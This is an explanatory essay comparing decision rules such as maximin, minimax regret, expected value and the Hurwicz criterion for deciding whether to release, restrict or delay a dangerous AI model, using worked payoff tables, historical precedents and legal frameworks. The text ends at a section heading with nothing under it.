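# Minimax regret, maximin and other decision rules for releasing, restricting or delaying dangerous AI capabilities

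## Choosing among release, restriction and delay when the odds are unknown

Suppose a company has trained an AI model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. Defenders could use it to find and patch holes in their own systems, but attackers could use it to find the same holes and break in. The company's tests and outside experts have given conflicting answers about which side would gain more, and nobody can give a probability that other informed people would accept. The company, or a government with power over it, still has to decide whether to release the model, restrict who may use it or delay its release.

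Decision theory, the study of how to choose well when results are uncertain, offers several rules for deciding whether to release, restrict or delay a dangerous AI capability. Only some of these rules need probabilities, and people who agree on every fact can reach different conclusions by using different rules.

The company has roughly three options. It can release the model to the general public. It can restrict the model by limiting access to vetted users or blocking some functions. Or it can delay, giving nobody outside the company access for now. If people use the model through the company's servers, the company can cut them off the next day. But if it publishes the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), anyone can run or alter a copy, and the company cannot recall those copies.

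### Risk and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where a person can assign probabilities to the possible outcomes, as a casino or a life insurer does, from uncertainty, where they can't. Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* summarises Knight as saying that numerical probabilities did not apply when the decision-maker knew no relevant frequencies or could not calculate the odds in advance, or when the event was in some sense unique, or the decision important and once-and-for-all. A new AI capability fits that description fairly well, because it has no track record and no symmetry, like that of a die, from which to calculate the odds.

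John Maynard Keynes made much the same distinction. He contrasted roulette and life expectancy with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead. About the war and the copper price, he wrote, "We simply do not know." He also noticed that people have to act anyway, and that they tend to do so as if they had calculated a weighted sum of the advantages.

Other theorists, including Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage, replied that the sum can always be worked out, because the bets a person will take reveal their probabilities if those bets are orderly enough. Ellsberg responded in 1961 with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 balls in an unknown mix. He reported that most people would rather draw from the known urn whether the prize is on red or on black. No probabilities fit both preferences, because the first implies that people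 expect fewer than 50 red balls in the unknown urn and the second implies that they expect fewer than 50 black ones. His evidence was a collection of informal responses, though he cited a nearly identical experiment by John Chipman that had the same result. These findings describe how people choose and don't settle whether they should choose that way.

Deep uncertainty is now the usual name for Knight's second condition, in which people can describe the possible outcomes but the probabilities are unknown or disputed. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, treat "Knightian uncertainty" and "ambiguity" as synonyms for it. They also point out that the decision-maker has to list the possible states of the world in advance, so the theory covers "known unknowns" but not harms that nobody has thought of.

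Many cases also fall between the two conditions. Advisers who can't agree on a single probability may still agree that it lies between 20% and 50%, and some of the rules can use that range.

### Options, scenarios and payoffs

Each of the rules uses a table. The rows are the decision-maker's options, and the columns are scenarios, or ways the world may turn out. Each cell holds a payoff, a number for how good or bad that option is in that scenario.

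The decision-maker's choice must not change how likely each scenario is. Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, assume this explicitly in their work on energy planning, but acknowledge that real decisions can be self-reinforcing, since a choice made today may make the future that suits it more likely. AI scenarios need careful wording to meet this condition. "Criminals use the model to shut down a hospital" is a poor scenario because releasing the model makes it more likely. "The model would help attackers more than defenders if both had it" is better because its truth doesn't depend on what the company does.

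Here is a small table with two scenarios of that kind. The payoffs are invented.

| | Capability proves harmless | Capability proves dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −100 |
| Restrict | 60 | −40 |
| Delay | 0 | −10 |

Release could bring the largest benefit and the largest harm. Restriction gives up some of the benefit and avoids more than half of the harm. Delay brings no benefit and still leads to a small loss in the dangerous scenario, for example because defenders miss the chance to prepare for similar tools from elsewhere.

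Filling in such a table for a real model would be hard, probably harder than applying the rules to it. Maximin needs only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst. Expected value and minimax regret also depend on the sizes of the gaps between outcomes, so patched software, stolen records, lost lives and lost revenue all have to go on one numerical scale. Someone has to claim, for example, that moving from Delay to Release in the harmless scenario is worth ten times what Delay loses in the dangerous one.

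Before using any rule, it makes sense to look for dominated options. One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every scenario and better in at least one. A fourth option that paid −5 and −30, for example, would be discarded because Delay beats it in both columns. Dominitz and Manski describe a near-consensus among researchers on discarding dominated options when finding them requires no resources. No option in the table above is dominated. Release is best if the capability is harmless, and Delay is best if it is dangerous. Restrict beats Delay in the harmless scenario (60 against 0) and Release in the dangerous one (−40 against −100). Dominitz and Manski write that there is no single optimal procedure for choosing among undominated options, only reasonable ones.

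Most decision rules that avoid probabilities date from around 1950. The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin in work that began in 1939 and ended in a 1950 book. Savage reviewed the book in 1951, found maximin too pessimistic and suggested the rule now called minimax regret. According to *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020), the economist Leonid Hurwicz set out a third rule in February 1951, in a discussion paper for the Cowles Commission, an economics research body. Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951) examined the axioms behind the various rules. Equal weighting is much older. Luce and Raiffa's survey *Games and Decisions* (1957) credits it to Jacob Bernoulli, who died in 1705.

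### What each rule picks

**Maximin** selects the option whose worst payoff is least bad. The worst payoffs are −100 for Release, −40 for Restrict and −10 for Delay, so maximin selects Delay. The 100 and the 60 don't affect the choice, so maximin would still select Delay if a harmless release were worth a million.

**Minimax regret** starts from a different quantity. Regret is the gap, within one scenario, between what an option yields and what the best option for that scenario would have yielded. In symbols, if w(c, s) is the payoff of option c in scenario s, the regret of c in s is the largest payoff available in s minus w(c, s). In the harmless column the best payoff is 100. In the dangerous column it is −10. Subtracting gives:

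| | Regret if harmless | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| Restrict | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Delay | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The rule selects Restrict, whose largest regret is the smallest of the three. Delay, the maximin choice, now comes last because the regret from delaying a harmless model is greater than the regret from releasing a dangerous one. This ranking depends on the invented numbers. If the payoff for releasing a dangerous model were −120 instead of −100, Release would have a largest regret of 110 and come last, while Restrict would still come first.

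**Expected value** needs a probability. It multiplies each payoff by the chance of its scenario and adds up the results. (Expected utility is the same sum with outcomes measured by how much they matter to the chooser, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls it the orthodox theory.) Let p be the probability that the capability is dangerous. Then:

- Release is worth 100 − 200p.
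- Restrict is worth 60 − 100p.
- Delay is worth −10p.

Release and Restrict are tied at p = 0.4, and Restrict and Delay are tied at p = 2/3, or about 0.67. Under the rule, the choice is Release below 0.4, Restrict between 0.4 and 0.67, and Delay above that. Two advisers who follow the rule and put the probability of danger at 45% and 65% don't need to settle their disagreement, since both would choose Restrict. If they put it at 35% and 45%, they would still need to settle it, because one would choose Release and the other Restrict.

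These cut-offs depend heavily on the payoffs. If the payoff for a dangerous release is −1,000 instead of −100, the cut-off for switching from Release to Restrict drops from 0.4 to 0.04. The choices under maximin and minimax regret stay the same.

**Equal weights**, also known as the principle of insufficient reason, treats every scenario as equally likely when no evidence favours any of them. With two scenarios, p = 0.5. Release then averages 0, Restrict 10 and Delay −5, so Restrict is the best option under this rule.

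**Maxmin expected utility** applies when people can agree on a range for p but not on a single value. It computes each option's expected figure for every probability in the range and selects the option whose lowest figure is highest. Suppose the range is 0.2 to 0.5. Every option in the table does worse as p rises, so the lowest figures all occur at 0.5. They are 0, 10 and −5, as in the last paragraph, so the rule again selects Restrict. If the range is 0.1 to 0.3, the lowest figures are 40, 30 and −3, and the rule selects Release. If the range is 0 to 1, the rule becomes maximin. Anderson and Zachary derive the same result for costs.

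**The Hurwicz rule** mixes the best and worst payoffs of each option. The chooser sets an optimism weight a between 0 and 1, and each option scores a times its best payoff plus (1 − a) times its worst. Release scores 200a − 100, Restrict 100a − 40 and Delay 10a − 10. Delay wins when a is below 1/3, Restrict from there up to 0.6, and Release above 0.6. At a = 0 the rule is maximin. (Authors differ on which end the weight attaches to. Luce and Raiffa put it on the worst payoff, so their 1 corresponds to 0 here.)

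**Robust satisficing** means choosing an option that meets a set standard in as many plausible scenarios as possible. If the standard is "no worse than −50", Restrict and Delay meet it in both scenarios and Release in only one. If it is "at least 50", Release and Restrict meet it in one scenario and Delay in none. Restrict ties for first under both standards, but two scenarios are too few for this rule to distinguish well between the options.

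### Trouble with equal weights and the Hurwicz rule

The answer that equal weighting gives depends on how someone divides up the possibilities, so it is a less modest response to ignorance than it sounds. Luce and Raiffa illustrate this with an organism that can be described as staying still or moving, which makes two scenarios, or as staying still, moving left or moving right, which makes three. Equal weighting gives staying still a probability of one half under the first description and one third under the second.

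The same thing happens in the AI table. If "dangerous" is split into three scenarios with identical payoffs, one each for attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids, each of the four scenarios gets a weight of one quarter and the danger has a total weight of 0.75. Release then averages −50, Restrict −15 and Delay −7.5, so the rule picks Delay. If "harmless" is split in two instead, the weight of the danger falls to one third and the rule picks Release. The choice changes even though nobody has learned anything new about the model. A defender of the rule can reply that the scenarios on a sensible list are about equally likely, while those on other lists aren't. Luce and Raiffa consider that reply weak until someone explains what "equally likely" means in practice. The reply also seems to require the same judgement that the company was unable to make.

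The Hurwicz rule avoids this problem because splitting a scenario into identical parts doesn't change an option's best or worst payoff. But the rule needs an optimism weight, which Luce and Raiffa suggest finding through a simple choice. A person considers an option with a payoff of 1 in one scenario and 0 in the other, then says what certain payoff they would accept in its place. That payoff is their optimism weight. Someone who answers 3/8 would pick Restrict in the AI table, but only by a small margin.

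The Hurwicz cut-offs of 1/3 and 0.6 equal 1 minus the expected-value cut-offs of 2/3 and 0.4. This happens only because the table has two scenarios and every option does best in the harmless one and worst in the dangerous one, so the weight on the best payoff has the same place in the arithmetic as the probability of harmlessness. A third scenario would break the match, because if Release paid any amount between −100 and 100 in it, the Hurwicz score for Release would stay the same while its expected value would depend on that amount.

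Luce and Raiffa report an extreme case that critics have used against the Hurwicz rule. One option yields 0 in the first of a hundred scenarios and 1 in the other ninety-nine. Another yields 1 in the first and 0 in the rest. The rule scores them equally, whatever the weight, though most people would readily take the first option. Luce and Raiffa also give the answer Hurwicz would make, which is that preferring the first option assumes the truth is more likely to lie among ninety-nine scenarios than in one, and a completely ignorant person has no grounds for assuming that. If you accept that the hundred columns are just one way of dividing up the possibilities, the case reduces to a table with two columns, 0 and 1 against 1 and 0, where indifference seems reasonable.

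So it would be nice to have a rule that doesn't care how finely someone has sliced the scenarios and that also respects dominance. For a chooser who treats the scenarios as interchangeable and ranks options consistently, there is no such rule. *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism* gives the proof, which Johan Gustafsson reached by a slightly different route. With three scenarios it goes like this:

1. Let X pay 0, 1, 1 and let Y pay 1, 0, 0. Neither option distinguishes between the last two scenarios, so merge them. The comparison becomes 0, 1 against 1, 0.
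2. If the scenarios are interchangeable, those two are equally good. If slicing doesn't matter, X and Y are therefore equally good as well.
3. Let Z pay 0, 0, 1. It has the same payoffs as Y in a different order, so Y and Z are equally good.
4. It follows that X and Z are equally good. But X is never worse than Z, and in the second scenario it is better.

No rule here can have every desirable property. Equal weighting respects dominance, but its ranking depends on how the future is divided into scenarios. Hurwicz's rule, like maximin, doesn't depend on that division, but it can rank a dominated option level with the one that dominates it. Luce and Raiffa consider this trivial to fix by removing dominated options before applying the rule. That is good enough for picking a winner, but the comparisons between pairs of options no longer form one consistent ranking. *A Generalised Hurwicz Criterion*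 (2020) instead sorts each option's payoffs from worst to best and weights every position, not only the worst and best. This preserves dominance as long as no weight is zero, but the number of scenarios matters again, and if all the weights are the same, the rule is equal weighting.

A board that can't settle on one rule could apply several and rank each pair of options the way most of the rules do. This would work well enough on the AI table, where minimax regret and equal weights both pick Restrict and only maximin doesn't, but it can fail in other cases. Luce and Raiffa tried it with maximin, equal weights and a Hurwicz rule that puts a quarter of the weight on the best payoff and the rest on the worst. Their three options were A, which pays (2, 12, −3), B, which pays (5, 5, −1), and C, which pays (0, 10, −2). Two of the three rules rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above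 A, so the majority rankings form a cycle and no option comes out best.

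## The case for avoiding the worst outcome

Maximin selects Delay in the AI table, however unlikely the danger is and however much good a harmless release might bring. Few people defend the rule for every choice. In *Maximin* (2020), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, then describes conditions under which it becomes attractive. Its best defenders have also argued for it only in particular circumstances, so the case for applying it to AI depends largely on whether decisions about AI systems are among them.

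### Nature as an opponent

Wald came to the rule through statistics. A statistician might have to accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a few of them, with a loss that depends on the true state of the batch. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, treated this as a two-player game of the kind that the mathematician John von Neumann had analysed, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Nature picks the true state, the statistician picks a procedure, and neither sees the other's choice. (Wald counted losses, so he minimised the maximum loss. With payoffs instead of losses, that is maximin.)

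This kind of caution makes sense against a real opponent. If both players use their cautious strategies, which may involve choosing at random, neither can do better by learning the other's strategy. But nature isn't trying to beat anyone, and Wald, who developed the rule, conceded that we can hardly say it wants to maximise our losses. He claimed only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did, because the statistician doesn't know nature's choice.

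Wald also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, the maximin choice is the one an expected-value maximiser would make if they held the "least favourable" probabilities, which are those that make the best available option's expected payoff as low as possible. In the AI table, the best expected payoff falls from 100 when danger is impossible to −10 when danger is certain. The least favourable probability of danger is therefore 1, and Delay is the best option at that probability. With these numbers, following maximin amounts to acting as though the capability were certainly dangerous.

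Some AI harms do involve an opponent, since criminals who got hold of the model would look for the most damaging way to use it. But they don't decide whether the model helps attackers more than defenders. Their ingenuity justifies assigning Release a very low payoff in the dangerous scenario, but it isn't evidence that this scenario is the true one.

### Rawls's three conditions

The philosopher John Rawls gave maximin its most famous use in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society without knowing what place they would have in it, and argued that they would choose with the worst place in mind. He didn't think people should choose this way in general. He called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, which have three features:

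- The chooser has no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls thought that these features worked best in combination and that the clearest case for maximin had all three to the highest degree.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used John Rawls's conditions for applying maximin to build a core version of the precautionary principle. Versions of that principle hold that serious possible harm justifies protective action before anyone has proven the harm. In one of Gardiner's examples, option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone with no idea of the odds would be foolish to pick A for another $50. Gardiner added that the threats must be realistic,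 since otherwise any far-fetched catastrophe could be a reason to reject any plan, including the precaution itself.

Gardiner believed that climate change met the conditions, because the climate system is too complex for reliable odds, the harm might be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. *There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to him, disputes that his principle captures people's intuitions even about environmental cases. It instead describes a handful of precautionary practices in navigation, which can't be ranked as stronger or weaker versions of one principle. That is a fair challenge to the word "core", but maximin could still be reasonable wherever Rawls's conditions hold.

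So do they hold for a company deciding whether to withhold an AI model?

**No reliable probabilities.** The company in the running example partly meets this condition, because its tests conflict and its experts are divided. But advisers who disagree may still agree on a range of probabilities, which maximin would ignore. Sunstein thinks that pure ignorance is rare in regulation, but he doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. The condition is probably easier to meet for unprecedented harms like that one than for a model's skill at finding software flaws, which people can test.

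**Unacceptable alternatives.** A payoff of −100 might stand for deaths in hospitals across several countries, which few people would accept for the sake of a product launch. It is less clear whether the −40 for Restrict is unacceptable. If it stands for a bad but bearable outcome, the condition counts only against Release and gives no reason to prefer Delay to Restrict. Delay must also have no unacceptable outcomes, which is true in the table but may not be if attackers are about to get similar tools elsewhere.

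The condition that the company has **little interest in further gains** is the hardest to meet. Delay guarantees −10, so the company would have to care very little about the 60 it could get from restricted access or the 100 from full release. For a model that finds software flaws, those gains include hospitals patching their systems before anyone attacks them. Someone who regards disabled hospitals as unacceptable can't easily claim to care little about protecting them.

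The condition is more plausible for a short delay, when most of the benefit will still arrive later, or for a model that does little more than existing ones. A government may also meet the condition more easily than a company if most of the gain is the company's revenue. A permanent ban on a useful general-purpose system would be very hard to defend this way.

### Harsanyi's flight to Chicago

In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), the economist John Harsanyi argued that maximin leads to absurd decisions. He imagined someone in New York with two job offers. One is tedious, badly paid and in New York. The other is interesting, well paid and in Chicago, but taking it means catching a plane, which might crash. The worst outcome of going to Chicago is death, so maximin recommends the tedious job, however small the chance of a crash. Harsanyi pointed out that the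 same reasoning would stop people from crossing the street.

This is a strong argument against using maximin for everything, but it has less force against Rawls's restricted version. The New Yorker can look up crash rates and cares a great deal about having the better job, so two of Rawls's three conditions for using maximin fail. These conditions can also fail for AI, and a developer who applies maximin without checking them is making the same mistake as the New Yorker.

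Economists also objected that maximin requires infinite aversion to risk. Richard Musgrave wrote in 1974 that people may well accept a lower guaranteed minimum in return for a chance at larger gains, and that anyone whose aversion to risk is less than infinite won't choose maximin. In the AI table, maximin selects Delay even if the chance of danger is one in a million. A very cautious person who uses probabilities might treat the difference between −10 and −40 as far more serious than the difference between 0 and 60. But unless their caution has no limit, they will prefer Restrict once the chance of danger is small enough.

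Sunstein considers this objection mistaken because risk aversion is an attitude towards odds, and the case for maximin concerns situations in which nobody knows the odds. Those who agree with Musgrave can reply, as Milton Friedman did, with Savage's argument that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein accepts this, and notes that the choices of his two Labradors reveal probabilities too, but he denies that these probabilities must be based on evidence. The philosopher Jon Elster similarly wrote that getting a probability out of someone doesn't make it rational to act on it.

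I think the fairest reading of this exchange is that it protects maximin only where ignorance is close to total.

Sunstein himself accepts that the objection has force when people know a range of probabilities. If they know the chance of disaster lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin still requires them to give up almost anything to avoid it. Maxmin expected utility uses the range, and in the AI table it would select Release, whose lowest expected payoff would be 99.9.

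Worst-case reasoning can also rest on risk-avoidance, the idea that people should pay more attention to worse scenarios even when they know the exact probabilities. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes this from dislike of unknown odds and defends it as the better basis for precaution. An argument based on risk-avoidance would still hold if good probability estimates became available. Moderate risk-avoidance gives bad scenarios extra attention without ignoring the rest, so a moderately risk-avoidant New Yorker could still fly to Chicago despite the risk of a crash.

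### When caution costs little

Sunstein lists four conditions under which maximin is attractive: the worst cases are very bad and reasonably likely; they are unlikely but so bad that they still dominate the expected value; the probabilities have "fat tails", with very bad outcomes more probable than merely bad ones; or nobody can assign probabilities at all. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis can justify eliminating disasters that are likely or enormous, and it can account for fat tails because they are a feature of the probabilities. Maximin is therefore needed as a separate rule only when nobody can assign probabilities.

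Even then, the case for maximin may be trivial, because hardly anyone needs it to justify caution when caution sacrifices little. If people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for a dollar, they should obviously pay it. Suppose that in the harmless scenario the payoffs were only 5 for Release and 3 for Restrict, with the rest of the AI table unchanged. Maximin would still select Delay. Minimax regret would too, because Delay's largest regret would be 5, against 30 for Restrict and 90 for Release. Expected value would also select Delay if the chance of danger were above about 9%.

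The main disputes are about cases where caution is expensive. Sunstein imagines a society that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with as many lesser hazards with probabilities of up to 90%. It can eliminate any of them, but only at a high cost. A society that followed maximin might spend everything on eliminating one catastrophe and have nothing left to prevent terrible things that were almost certain to happen.

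He suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and how much people give up by avoiding it. They can often answer both questions without probabilities if they can say roughly how far apart the outcomes are. If one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15, maximin selects the first. That choice is sensible if the extra point of loss is a matter of life and death, but not if it's a minor inconvenience.

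In the AI table, this test favours Restrict, because choosing Delay instead improves the worst case by 30 points but gives up 60 points in the best case. If the worst case for Restrict were −100, the test would favour Delay, by 90 points to 60. With two options and two scenarios like these, comparing the two gaps is the same as minimising the largest regret, so Sunstein's test departs somewhat from maximin.

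Sunstein warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in wealth, health and safety. Maximin gives no weight to what he calls "miracles", the very large benefits of low or unknown probability that some technologies offer. But he also considers strong protective measures reasonable when a genuine catastrophe has an unknown probability and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, and he includes AI among his examples.

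The law professor Matthew Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, is less hesitant, and calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a maximin strategy. He cites a survey in which, by his account, most AI experts gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something equivalent. He also thinks forecasters can estimate the risk by multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it. This fits awkwardly with maximin, because if those estimates are good enough to act on, regulators can weigh expected harms against expected benefits instead. If they aren't, they may still show that the threat is realistic, as Gardiner requires, but Tokson would then need to show that the gains matter little. The policy he supports, California's SB 1047, is also milder than maximin. The bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed, would have imposed basic safety requirements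 on developers of the most advanced models.

### When every option could end in extinction

Delaying a model can't reduce the chance of human extinction to zero, because another developer's system, an engineered pandemic or an asteroid could still cause it. Suppose the AI table has a third scenario in which humanity dies out whatever this company does, with a payoff of −1,000 for every option. All three options then have the same worst payoff, so maximin no longer favours Delay.

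The company could break the tie by comparing the second-worst payoffs, which are −100, −40 and −10, and Delay would again rank first. But the tie-break applies only if the worst payoffs are exactly equal. If people got some use out of a released model before extinction, the payoff for Release in that scenario might be −990, and maximin would then select Release.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2013 that because nobody can remove every chance of extinction, following maximin means choosing whatever is best on the assumption that extinction is coming. He wrote that this would imply we should all start partying as if there were no tomorrow.

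Bostrom's alternative, which he calls maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe (extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects). Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* describes it as a rule of thumb for people pursuing the impartial good. Maxipok makes the choice between release and delay matter again, but it requires probabilities. It requires less information than expected value does, because a developer only has to know which option makes catastrophe least likely, not how likely catastrophe is. Even this ranking may be hard to establish, since releasing a powerful security tool could raise the chance of catastrophe by helping attackers or lower it by helping defenders, and experts may disagree about which effect is larger.

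A rule that considers only the chance of the worst outcome would recommend holding back a medical AI system for ten years if that lowered the chance of extinction by one in a trillion, however many patients died in the meantime.

The philosopher Martin Peterson showed in 2006 that precautionary rules of this type conflict with other plausible principles of choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2024) extends his results to cases in which people can't compare every probability or every value. One conflict arises under the rule that the option less likely to be fatal is better, and that options equally likely to be fatal are equally acceptable. Suppose two treatments each kill 1% of patients. The first leaves most survivors disabled and cures a few, while the second cures most survivors and leaves a few disabled. The second is plainly better, but under the rule they are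 equally acceptable.

Stewart acknowledges that a supporter of precaution might drop the tie clause and let other considerations decide ties. The treatments would then no longer be a problem, but a tiny difference in the chance of death would still outweigh any other advantage. Peterson and Stewart's further results for a version without the tie clause assume an Archimedean condition, which broadly prevents any one consideration from having infinitely more weight than another. Someone who thinks extinction outweighs everything else could reject that condition, but would then have to accept the result in the medical example above.

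MacAskill and Assadi (2026) object in *Against Maxipok* that the rule makes sense only if possible futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many futures lie in between, improving the world that survives could matter as much as making survival more likely. A developer might then have good reason to care who gets access to a powerful system, and on what terms, even if this didn't change the chance of extinction.

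### Earlier scientific alarms

*The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum, 2014) recounts how some of the scientists building the first atomic bomb worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Physicists had been working on the question since 1942, and their calculations made ignition look extremely unlikely. The United States tested the bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere didn't ignite, then or in the more than 2,000 later tests. A report on the calculations, dated August 1946, still concluded that the complexity of the argument made "further work on the subject highly desirable". Strict maximin would have forbidden the test if ignition counted as a realistic threat, but the scientists relied on physics to decide that it didn't.

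Biologists were more cautious about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments, including some that might give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, replaced most of the moratorium with safety measures matched to the estimated risk of each experiment, but kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them. Berg wrote in 2008 that researchers had since carried out countless experiments without a reported incident. The pause was short and applied only to particular experiments, so it came closer to meeting Rawls's condition about gains than a long general ban would have.

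The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, while American farmers planted them widely. In 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had caused undue delay, and in 2016 the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than conventional ones. Gardiner had used the crops as a good case for his principle, but Sunstein now thinks that example looks badly out of date.

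These outcomes don't prove that caution was a mistake, since the people involved couldn't have known them in advance. Listing only fears that didn't come true would also be one-sided. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide because she wanted better safety data. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children.

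### Precaution in law

Legal versions of the precautionary principle vary a lot in strength, as Sunstein (2002) shows in *The Paralyzing Principle*. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The stronger 1998 Wingspread Declaration puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Sunstein doesn't object to the Rio version, but he argues that the strong version forbids every course of action, including doing nothing, because each carries risks. For example, strict testing of new drugs protects people from bad ones but also deprives them of good ones, and a ban on nuclear power may increase the use of coal.

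The cost of a regulation can do harm, because poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites disputed estimates of one death for every $7 million to $50 million of regulatory spending. At the low end, a $200 million rule could lead to almost 30 deaths. One proposed limit on arsenic in American drinking water would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives a year, though in the worst case over 100 lives were at stake. A strong precautionary principle could therefore count against both adopting the rule and rejecting it. It could also count against both releasing the AI model and withholding it, because if the model is withheld, attackers may exploit flaws that it would have helped defenders fix.

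EU law tries to avoid this problem by requiring officials to consider the risks of precaution as well as its benefits. The EU's main treaty bases environmental policy on the precautionary principle, in an article that Carter and Peterson consider too vague to be a useful decision rule. In February 2000 the European Commission issued a Communication explaining how it would use the principle. It said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, consistent with earlier measures and open to revision, and that officials should examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting. Its approach, which also rejects zero risk as a goal, is very different from maximin.

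The United States went further towards worst-case reasoning and then retreated. From 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body, required federal agencies to include a worst-case analysis when they went ahead with a project despite missing important information about its effects. They had to describe the worst case and indicate how probable it was, but they didn't have to choose the project with the least bad worst case. The Council withdrew the requirement in 1986. Agencies instead had to consider reasonably foreseeable effects, including unlikely catastrophes, if credible scientific evidence supported them and they weren't pure conjecture. Gardiner similarly requires threats to be realistic.

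Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They base this on the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, and on the duty to protect life under human rights law. In their view, the lack of scientific agreement about the probability of extinction doesn't excuse a state from regulating. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the precautionary principle's exact contours, so a court might not accept it as a general principle of international law. If a court did, a state would still have to decide what kind of regulation was enough, because testing or restricted access could satisfy a duty to reduce the risk, as could delay.

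The EU has more concrete powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. If its evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk across the EU, it can ask the developer to reduce that risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where necessary. Developers that don't comply can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can act before harm is proven, but the mere possibility of a disaster wouldn't count as a substantiated concern.

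## The case for minimising the largest regret

In his 1951 review of Wald's book, Savage responded to maximin by keeping its worst-case reasoning but applying it to regrets instead of losses. He argued that a scenario that is bad whatever anyone does shouldn't determine the choice. Under maximin, an unavoidable extinction could determine it. We can see how using regrets prevents this by adding a milder disaster to the AI table, in which two states start a cyberwar regardless of what the company does. The model makes almost no difference to the outcome, though defenders do very slightly better if they have it.

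| | Harmless | Dangerous | Cyberwar regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 100 | −100 | −200 |
| Restrict | 60 | −40 | −205 |
| Delay | 0 | −10 | −210 |

Every option's worst payoff is now in the last column, so maximin selects Release because of a 5-point advantage there. The 60-point difference between Release and Restrict in the dangerous scenario has no effect on the choice. If the −200 and the −210 were swapped, maximin would select Delay with equally little justification.

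The regrets in the cyberwar column are 0, 5 and 10, because the best available payoff there is −200. The largest regrets are still 90 for Release, 40 for Restrict and 100 for Delay, so minimax regret still selects Restrict, even if the two cyberwar payoffs are swapped.

Anderson and Zachary describe the same problem in energy planning. British homes might switch to hydrogen heating, which would require expensive new infrastructure. A planner who minimised the largest total cost would let that expense influence how many power stations to build, although the expense has nothing to do with power stations. A cost that is the same for every option cancels out when the planner calculates regret, so the planner doesn't have to estimate it. Similarly, an AI company would have to estimate how much each option changes the damage from cybercrime, but not the total damage.

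Minimising expected regret and maximising expected value always lead to the same choice, because measuring every payoff in a scenario against the best one available there doesn't change the gaps between options. Using regret instead of payoffs can change the choice only for people who judge options by their worst case. Even then, it makes no difference if the best available payoff is the same in every scenario, as Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making*.

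### Whether evidence can change the choice

Savage also called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that people who followed it could end up acting as if they were completely ignorant, however many relevant experiments they had run. Suppose the company has a test that is wrong 10% of the time, whether the capability is harmless or dangerous. The company could release the model if the result is "harmless" and delay it if the result is "dangerous".

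In the dangerous scenario, this policy releases the model one time in ten, for an average payoff of −19, compared with −10 for always choosing Delay. A company using maximin would therefore ignore the test. It would ignore even a test that was wrong only 1% of the time, because the average payoff would be −10.9, still below −10.

Following the test has an average regret of 10 in the harmless scenario and 9 in the dangerous one. Choosing Restrict without looking at the test has a largest regret of 40. Following the test is therefore the better choice under minimax regret, and only a policy that involves some randomising could do better.

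In common types of trial with equal numbers of patients on each treatment, minimax regret comes close to choosing whichever treatment had the better average result, while maximin ignores the results. Manski considers this the main practical reason for preferring minimax regret in medicine. But *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) shows that a plan that minimises the largest regret before the data arrive may no longer look best afterwards.

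### Reasons for limiting regret

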